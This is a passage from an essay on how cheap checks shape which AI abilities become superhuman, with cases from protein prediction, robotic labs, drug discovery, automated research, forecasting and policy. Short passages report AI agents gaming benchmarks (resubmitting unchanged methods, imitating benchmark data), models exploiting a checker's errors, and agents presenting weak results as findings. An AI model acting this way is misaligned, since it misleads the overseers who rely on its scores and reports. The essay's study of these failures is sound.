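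The theorem assumes that the untrained model's solutions vary widely in how quickly they succeed, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing one well above its own average. When Setlur and colleagues reduced the variation in a toy experiment, imitation did better than checking. The theorem also assumes that the expert is fairly similar to the untrained model, so it doesn't cover learning from a far better teacher.

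The theorem compares two training methods and sets no upper limit on what imitation can achieve. It treats n labels as equivalent to n expert solutions, regardless of how hard either is to obtain. A label for a mathematics answer takes almost no effort to obtain, but a label for a new drug may take years of trials, while the medical literature already contains many expert solutions to imitate. The checker can be a learned model, so the result doesn't require an exact check for every new problem. But in the toy experiment, the learned checker seemed to become less accurate as answers got longer, and the model began to exploit its errors.

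### Which abilities should come first?

Each explanation of how generators become excellent predicts a different order of progress.

| Main source of ability | What should become superhuman first | What should come late |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checks on the task itself | Games, formal proofs and algorithms with a measurable score | Work that people judge differently or that shows results slowly |
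| Transfer from checkable tasks | The same tasks, soon followed by others that need careful reasoning, such as diagnosis | Work that depends on taste or on facts nobody has recorded |
| Pooled human text | Broad knowledge, and tasks where people make different mistakes | Tasks where experts share the same mistakes or have written little |
| Fast human reactions | Persuasion and writing that people like at once | Work whose faults show only later |

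Systems succeeded in Go, algorithm design and mathematics in roughly the order we would expect if success depended on how easy the results are to check. But the systems that solved the 2025 olympiad problems and Navier–Stokes did not need a formal check at every step of the search, which suggests that the models already had much of the ability. They may have gained it by training on other problems that are easy to check.

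By 2026 AI systems had also exceeded experts' scores on graduate-level science questions and structured diagnostic cases. Either transfer or pooled text would explain this. Goel and colleagues' results on research plans fit the prediction about fast reactions, since experts preferred the trained model's plans overall but usually found them less feasible. People still have a clear lead in physical work, but this doesn't help separate the explanations, because robots can't repeat attempts as easily as a program can and people have written down little of their manual skill.

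This comparison probably favours the necessity claim too much, because of the same selection effect that weakens Wei's evidence from benchmarks. A fairer test would use questions with clear but delayed answers, such as those about future world events. If more training on mathematics and code also made models better at forecasting, that would support the idea that skills transfer to tasks without a cheap check. If only their mathematics and code scores improved, the case that each task needs its own cheap check would be much stronger.

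## What does this imply for science?

Researchers choose a question, propose a hypothesis, test it and interpret the result. Each stage has its own checks, which differ greatly in cost and speed. The table gives rough estimates.

| Stage | Usual check | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Experts' opinions, and later whether the answer proved useful | About an hour per opinion, years to see usefulness |
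| Proposing a hypothesis | Comparison with known results, simulation, expert review | Seconds to days of computing, or about an hour of an expert's time |
| Testing it | Experiment | Minutes for some software, hours or days for a new powder, years for a drug |
| Interpreting the result | Reanalysis, peer review, replication | Hours to years |

The checks on choosing and interpreting rest mostly on human judgement, which is noisy even among specialists. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

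### What a cheap screen can save

As with the 1,000 research plans earlier, scientists can use a cheap check to decide which candidates to test properly. Suppose 5% of drug candidates work and only a trial can show which ones. Testing them at random takes 20 trials per success on average.

Now add a computer screen that passes 80% of good candidates (T) and 10% of bad ones (F). Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are good and 40 of those pass. Of the 950 bad ones, 95 pass. About 30% of the candidates that reach a trial are therefore good, and it takes about 3.4 trials to find one. In general, with a hit rate of π,

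trials per success = 1 + (F/T) × (1 − π)/π

If a trial costs $1 million and screening a candidate costs $100, screening cuts the cost per success from $20 million to about $3.4 million. The screen rejects a fifth of the good candidates, so the generator has to produce 25 candidates per success instead of 20, but screening all 25 costs only $2,500. By this calculation, even a screen that cost $600,000 per candidate would save a little money.

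The saving shrinks as F rises, which is likely if the generator and the screen learned from the same data and share their mistakes.

| Bad candidates that pass the screen (F) | Good share of those that pass | Trials per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 17% | 5.8 |
| 40% | 10% | 10.5 |
| 80% | 5% | 20 |

In the last row the screen passes good and bad candidates equally often, so it saves no trials and still discards a fifth of the good candidates. As with Weaver's combined checkers, adding a second screen helps only if its errors differ from the first's. A second screen with the same T and F would reduce the 3.4 trials to 1.3 if its errors were independent of the first's, and save nothing if they were identical.

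### Proteins: one experiment checks many predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes how researchers have to purify the protein, often find conditions in which it forms crystals, and then use X-rays or another method to work out where each atom is.

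Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested every two years whether computers can predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences, so research groups cannot copy the answers or tune a model to them. Independent assessors then compare the groups' predictions with the experimental results.

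*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that the 2024 round had 101 targets and received over 128,000 submissions, or about 1,270 per target. An experiment that takes a lot of work can therefore require little work per prediction if it is used to check enough of them. Training can also reuse the same experimental results many times. According to Inc. Russia, the public Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures found by experiment. Decades of slow laboratory work had produced a large set of reference answers before anyone used it to train today's models.

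AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, often with accuracy comparable to that of experiments. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round of CASP, groups predicted the correct overall fold for every part of the single proteins that the assessors examined. Some details remained difficult to predict, such as how a protein changes shape when it binds to another.

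Many groups now use a generator and a checker. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round of CASP, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), which relies on information provided by the centre. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel, scores the candidate structures and keeps the best. CASP also tests this selection step separately. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a challenge in which groups had to pick the best five structures from thousands generated by someone else's program.

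Predictions are much less reliable where few experimental answers are available. Inc. Russia cites one estimate that the Protein Data Bank has only about 10,000 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. On a test of 1,056 such structures, the open model OpenFold3 predicted about a third with high accuracy. After further training on 20,167 confidential structures from five drug companies, it did so for more than half. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot freely test the model, but the improvement came from more experimental data, which extra search could not have provided.

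### A robotic laboratory and its disputed results

A robotic laboratory can run its own experiments instead of relying on past ones. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe the A-Lab in Berkeley, which tries to make solid compounds that calculations predict to be stable:

1. Models trained on the scientific literature propose up to five recipes for a target compound.
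2. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them and grind the product.
3. An instrument scans the product with X-rays for eight minutes, and other models work out from the pattern which compounds it contains.
4. If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm uses the results so far to propose another recipe.

In 17 days the A-Lab tested 353 recipes, of which 30% produced their target. The researchers originally reported 41 new materials from 58 targets.

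In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, more disordered in structure than the predicted ones.

A screen can share the generator's errors when both rely on the same data. The A-Lab's targets came from a database that lists only ordered structures, because the usual calculations cannot represent a position shared by two elements. In an ordered compound, each kind of atom has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered one, two kinds of atoms share the same positions at random. The A-Lab used the same database to simulate the X-ray patterns it was looking for, so if a prediction was wrong about the order, the simulated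 pattern was based on the same mistake. X-ray measurements may not reveal the mistake either, since ordered and disordered versions can have nearly identical patterns.

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They also explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues treat many of these as already known materials. By its own researchers' count, the A-Lab's checker was therefore right at least 90% of the time about whether the lab had made its target, but critics found no new materials among the reported successes.

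Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, told critics that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, and that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The A-Lab has since added a technique that measures which elements a sample contains, according to Recatala Gomez (2026). The technique gives the checker information that the X-ray pattern lacks, but it averages over the sample, which can mislead if the powder is a mixture. It also does not show how the atoms are arranged, so it cannot settle the argument about disorder on its own.

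### Drug development

The early stages of drug discovery are becoming much faster. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, announced that its protein model had designed molecules that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days, and laboratory tests confirmed that the molecules bound tightly. Biohub says that getting one such candidate ready for human trials usually takes three to four years.

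Independent tests are also starting to appear. In a blinded contest called AIntibody, organisers made and tested 511 antibodies that 29 organisations had designed or selected with AI. The winner of one challenge, Aureka (2026), reports that its best antibody bound the target about 2,000 times more tightly than the one it started from. The target was part of the coronavirus spike, one of the most studied proteins in the world, and the organisers supplied a lot of screening data.

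Both results come from the developers' press releases and concern binding, which is a proxy for whether a drug helps patients. A molecule can bind well and still be toxic, fail to reach the right tissue, or act on a target that turns out not to matter for the disease.

Only trials in people can settle those questions. Getting from the first trial to approval typically takes about ten years, and roughly nine in ten candidates fail. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count of results for AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the molecules succeeded, well above the historical average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% did, close to the average. The numbers were small, and newer models may do better. But we would expect this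 pattern if computational screening is good at identifying molecules with the properties of a safe drug and much worse at identifying which ones will cure a disease.

### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

Where no simulator exists, scientists often rely on expert opinion to screen ideas. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well expert opinion predicts results. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models, some written by people and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to experienced researchers, who carried them out without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written them. Other experts reviewed the finished projects, also without knowing who or what had written the ideas.

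| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure beforehand and lower afterwards. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so it is not clear that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell by more on all four measures, and that difference was statistically significant.

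For individual ideas, the early ratings were mostly weakly related to the later ones. Among the AI ideas, those that experts first rated as more exciting tended to be rated as less exciting once they were carried out. A screen like this would save few trials, because it passes bad ideas almost as readily as good ones. It also seems to have a higher F for AI ideas than for human ones. Language models may be especially good at writing proposals that sound promising, while human researchers have often thought about what would go wrong in practice before they propose an idea.

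The system that wrote these ideas is old, and newer ones may produce better ones. The study is more informative about the checkers, the human experts who rated the ideas, because they have not changed in the way the systems have. The final scores are also opinions, but reviewers could base them on code and experimental results.

The better check was also far more expensive. Carrying out an idea took 103 hours on average, which at the study's rates ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus) comes to about $2,660 in pay, before computing costs. Reviewing a finished project took under an hour and cost $50.

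### AI research with a score to improve

AI research includes work that is very easy to check and work that is very hard to check, so it is a useful test of the argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that is easy to check. A model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness tests. A timer provides the score. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not mean real training has become 52 times faster.

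A second example comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic asked a group of AI agents to use a weak model to train a stronger one. It scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

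Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested more carefully whether such gains carry over. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score.

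The score combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the improvements together. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its average improvement is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. So an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark alone. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

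The best methods reduced all ten behaviours on another benchmark, which the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains did not generalise. Generalisation therefore required a varied set of checks, even though each check was easy to run.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. It does measure the value of easily obtained feedback, which only the agents could use.

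Monitoring still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark.

### AI research without one

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who had written the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

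The agents did all the engineering without help. Their hypotheses were close to those of the original researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

The lack of an easy check does not fully explain these failures. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later pointed out. Across dozens of revisions, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance. So the checker was fairly good at rejecting poor papers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. As with factoring, correctly rejecting every bad candidate doesn't help if the generator never produces a good one.

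This evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second test on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same result. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It took 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models for a better next step, without showing them what happened afterwards. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about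 20% of the time, which suggests that good human judgement was still well ahead.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could lead developers to wrongly conclude that their next system is safe. People struggle to judge answers to many questions in alignment research, so agents could produce convincing work on these questions with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent intended to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose their ten behaviours partly to avoid this problem, so their success gives little reason to trust automated research on questions without good benchmarks.

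### Will simulators and robots make checking cheap?

Expensive checks can become cheap. Determining a protein's shape once required laboratory work, but a model can now predict many shapes well enough to screen new designs. Robotic laboratories may make similar screening possible in other fields, because each experiment provides data for improving the screen. One such laboratory, the A-Lab, recorded which pairs of substances react and what they form. It could then skip recipes whose outcomes were already known, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80% for some targets.

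But a search can exploit a simulator's errors, as it can those of any imperfect checker. One of the A-Lab's targets was a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen. It appeared stable in calculations, partly because they wrongly showed a simpler compound of the same elements to be very unstable. Every attempt to make the target produced the simpler compound instead. More simulations with the same method would have repeated the error, but the experiments exposed it. Simulators therefore still need regular checks against real experiments, especially for candidates unlike anything in their training data.

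Robots also save more labour than time. The A-Lab heated each sample for four hours at its final temperature, and its furnaces held 32 samples at once. At about 21 recipes a day, it would take about 130 years to complete a search with a million candidates, like FunSearch's. More furnaces would shorten the search by running more experiments in parallel, but each reaction would still take as long.

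Some questions take years to answer because they are about what happens over years. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research a great deal, but acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. It also cites Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest parts of a process limit how much the whole can speed up. If a drug takes three and a half years to design and ten years to test in people, designing it instantly would shorten the total by only about a quarter.

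Better drug screens can save more money than time. If they raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, companies would need to test five candidates per approved drug instead of ten, but each set of trials would take just as long.

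## What does this imply for strategy and policy?

Decisions in business and government rarely get the controlled comparison that a drug trial provides. For example, a city council might want to know whether a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times, would be worthwhile.

Some effects would be measurable within days, because cameras count the cars. Others would take years, since people are slow to change jobs, move house or open a shop somewhere else. The council can also try only one policy at a time, and it can't search through a thousand of them if testing each one means imposing it on the whole city.

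Even after a congestion charge starts, nobody can observe the same city without it. If traffic falls by 15% in a year when petrol prices rise and more people work from home, nobody can tell from the traffic counts alone how much of the fall came from the charge. People also adapt, so a result from the first month may not hold in the third year. Drivers learn to arrive five minutes before charging begins, and delivery firms find routes around the zone. In business, competitors respond deliberately, and a price cut that wins customers in spring may start a price war by autumn.

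As with tax reform, people can also agree on the figures and still disagree about success. Suppose the charge would save better-off travellers time worth £50 million a year and cost poorer households £30 million a year. A councillor who counts every pound equally sees a gain of £20 million. Another, who thinks a pound lost by a poor household matters twice as much, sees a loss of £10 million. In general, with a weight of w on the poorer households' losses,

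net benefit in £ million = 50 − 30w

and the charge is worthwhile only if w is below about 1.67. Better data could correct the 50 and the 30, but no measurement of traffic or incomes can supply w, because w states how much one person's loss should count against another's gain. A survey could find out which weight most voters prefer. Whether the council should follow the majority is again a question about values.

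### How good are the human experts?

Managers and politicians have to learn from the same poor feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman, known for exposing the errors of intuition, and Klein, known for studying its successes, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise an infection before the blood tests come back positive. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not have reliable cues to learn from.

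An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which case applies. Kahneman and Klein describe financial and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term failures. The analysts are justifiably confident in their short-term judgements and tend to feel just as confident in their long-term ones.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if the cases people learn from match the cases they later judge, apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically. Their example of a wicked environment is a physician in early 20th-century New York who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions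 were always right because his unwashed hands were spreading it.

Hogarth and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch, all common in business. Outcomes may be missing, as when a manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. The population may have changed without the manager noticing. Or the decision may produce the result, as when the chosen candidates do well because they get the best mentors. A larger sample may not correct any of these errors. They would also affect a model that learned strategy from business history, since journalists write mostly about companies that succeeded.

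The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political questions. So in some of the fields where checking is hardest, a system could outperform human experts without being very good.

Simple formulas have often been more accurate than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas detect weak patterns that people miss, and apply them consistently. Most of the formulas needed past cases with known outcomes, so someone had already done the slow checks.

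One of these results required no data on whether the experts' judgments were right. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg took the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from patients' personality tests and fitted a separate formula to predict each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A clinician may judge the same case differently on different days, and the formula removes that noise, much as sampling at a low temperature let a chess model outplay the people it had learned from.

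This supports the idea that a system can exceed experts without a good checker, but only where the experts' judgement contains some signal. Kahneman and Klein believe that long-term political forecasting fails because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict. If they are right, a system could not do better, however badly people do. And if a system did become better than people, confirming the improvement would take decades of outcomes.

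### Events as a checker

Short-term forecasts are much easier to score. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

so a forecaster does best on average by stating an honest estimate of q. The second part of the formula is luck, and no forecaster can reduce it.

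A single question is a weak test of a forecaster because luck affects the score. Suppose several independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 points per question, but chance moves the difference by about 0.09 points on a typical question. It takes about 340 questions before the average advantage is twice its standard error, whereas Lean can check a proof in one run.

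Noise also affects training. If a model correctly gives an event a 70% probability and the event does not happen, the reward penalises a good forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the reward came from prices on busy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Prices are less noisy than outcomes, but a model trained to match the market cannot learn that the market is wrong. Models can still learn from outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model with 35 billion parameters trained on prediction-market questions and learned when to search for information. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt while its accuracy rose. Its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by 31%.

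Developers can also reuse old questions by giving a system only the information that was available before an event and comparing its forecast with what happened. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, they can wipe the system's memory and repeat this as often as they like, which is impossible with a human forecaster. They therefore have to wait for each outcome only once. The method fails if information about the outcome leaks into the test, and the supply of past events is limited. A thousand questions about 2025 also share many of the same causes, so a system learns less from them than it would from a thousand independent ones.

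AI forecasters improved quickly under these conditions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
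|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This implies a standard error of about three points, so either side could really have been ahead by several points. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depended on knowing which bots were good, and that requires scored questions.

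Elsewhere, bots have beaten human entrants outright. Hindustan Times reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, though the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The winning bot's developer estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Another developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it was the sixth-best return in the market's history and newspapers don't report the thousands of accounts that lost money.

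Claims that AI has matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, are more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. But the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to comparing improving systems with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The Metaculus comparison avoids this weakness by using live human opponents.

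A second objection is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction platforms. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none beat it convincingly after a correction for the number of tests. If a system matches superforecasters on these questions, that may show little more than that both stayed close to the market price.

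Even so, AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one company's AI produces one for a few dollars in ten minutes. General-purpose models trail the specialised forecasting systems by only about six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This is some evidence that skill carries over to tasks where the answer arrives late, although developers may have trained the general models on forecasting questions too.

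### Why a good forecast may not help with a decision

A council mainly wants to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions about what will happen. The experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

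Conditional questions are also hard to score. If the council considers ten designs and adopts one, forecasts about the other nine can never be scored. The remaining forecast may be accurate without showing what effect the design had. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, cities may introduce congestion charges when traffic is already getting worse, so an accurate forecaster would expect heavy traffic in cities with a charge, even if the charge reduces it.

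The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what it caused. This makes the check easy again, but it tests knowledge of Freeciv rather than of the world. The institute hopes that the loss of accuracy between ordinary and causal questions is similar in both, but nobody has shown this.

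Good AI forecasters are so new that their long-term forecasts remain almost untested. Forecasts of rare changes are also weak. Earlier in 2026, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One miss at 5% proves little, but Astral Codex Ten describes a pattern of human and AI forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when the past is a poor guide.

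### Opponents, customers and business plans

Meta's Cicero shows how far a composite system can get in a negotiation game when the rules determine who wins. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes the system. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make alliances in private conversations and then all move at once, and any of them may break a promise.

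Cicero first predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversations. A planning algorithm then looked for moves with a better expected result, penalizing those that people would be unlikely to make. A language model wrote messages to fit the chosen plan, and filters discarded messages that were nonsensical or would reveal too much. In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

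The rules of Diplomacy determine the result of a finished game, but not how a person will react to an offer. A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can settle on conventions that people do not share, which is harmless in Go but disastrous in an alliance. Cicero therefore learned from about 40,000 human games with recorded conversations, and a penalty for departing from human play kept its plans close to what people would do. A company that wants to practise negotiating with suppliers has neither a rule for scoring the outcome nor a comparable number of recorded negotiations.

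Profit is the closest thing to a final score in real business, and a field trial can compare it between groups. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some of them access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After about five months, the adviser had made no difference on average to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%.

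A current model might give better advice than GPT-4 did, but the difference between the two groups may persist if it comes from the owners. An adviser makes many plausible suggestions, and the owner has to pick the ones that suit the shop and carry them out. The owner is doing the checking, so a better model would help less if the owner still picked badly. The trial was not designed to test that explanation.

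With 320 businesses in each group, comparing 1,000 versions of the adviser would take about 320,000 businesses, and each round would last five months.

Researchers have also asked language models to judge business plans before anyone carries them out. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues had language models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models. Single evaluations by the language models were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that tended to resemble the experts'.

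The value of a model that imitates experts depends on how good their judgment is. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) followed the entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition. The judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profit three years later, and machine learning models trained on the actual outcomes did hardly better. A model that reproduced the judges' scores perfectly would be worthless for screening plans, because it would accept good and bad ones at about the same rate.

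### What do policy trials settle?

A randomised trial is a better way for governments to check some policies. Because the trial assigns the policy at random, the group that doesn't get it shows what would have happened without it. The cost of trials varies widely. Sending half of a group of taxpayers a reworded letter costs little if the tax office already records who pays. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which gave American families different insurance plans between 1974 and 1982, cost about $295 million in 2011 prices.

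It can also be unclear when to measure a result. From 1994, the American programme Moving to Opportunity offered about 4,600 families in public housing a chance at a voucher for moving to a less poor neighbourhood. Early studies found little effect on earnings. In 2016, Chetty, Hendren and Katz reported that children who were under 13 when their families received the offer and moved were earning about 31% more in their mid-twenties. A system that had learned from only the first decade of results would have missed this gain.

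Published trials can mislead too. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared trials of nudges (small changes such as reminders or simpler forms) in academic journals with 126 trials by two large American nudge units, which test such changes for government agencies. The units' trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the units' trials.

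DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in what the nudges were. That leaves little to be explained by policies weakening when governments apply them widely. The formula for accepted answers shows why small samples are harmful, if a statistically significant result is treated as acceptance by a checker. Suppose that 10% of ideas work and 5% of useless ones pass by luck. If trials are large enough to detect 80% of the useful ideas, 64% of the accepted ones work. If they detect only 30%, the figure drops to 40%. Small trials also exaggerate the size of real effects, because only a lucky overestimate is large enough to pass. An AI system that searched the published literature for the largest effects would collect these errors.

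Models may be able to screen ideas before a trial, as they do with drug candidates. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects, and had GPT-4 simulate how participants would respond. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90.

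Most of these experiments measured survey answers given shortly after people read something, rather than outcomes closer to policy, such as whether they paid a tax or found a job. A high correlation across 70 experiments also partly reflects knowing which kinds of treatment have large effects. An official usually has to choose between versions of the same letter, whose effects differ less. Accuracy was lower in very large studies that compare many treatments for one purpose, which are more like the official's choice. A rough screen could still save money by narrowing 50 letters to five for testing.

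### Taking a congestion charge apart

A composite system could do a lot of the work on a congestion charge, because parts of the decision can be checked quite well. The table gives rough estimates of how long each check takes.

| Part of the decision | Available check | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the traffic model | Tests, and comparison with past traffic counts | Minutes to hours |
| Revenue arithmetic | Independent recalculation | Seconds |
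| Traffic in the first months | Cameras and road sensors | Months |
| How much of the change the charge caused | A temporary trial, or comparison with similar cities | Months to years |
| Effects on housing, shops and jobs | Disputed statistical studies | Years |
| How to weigh one group's gains against another's losses | None that measurement can supply | |

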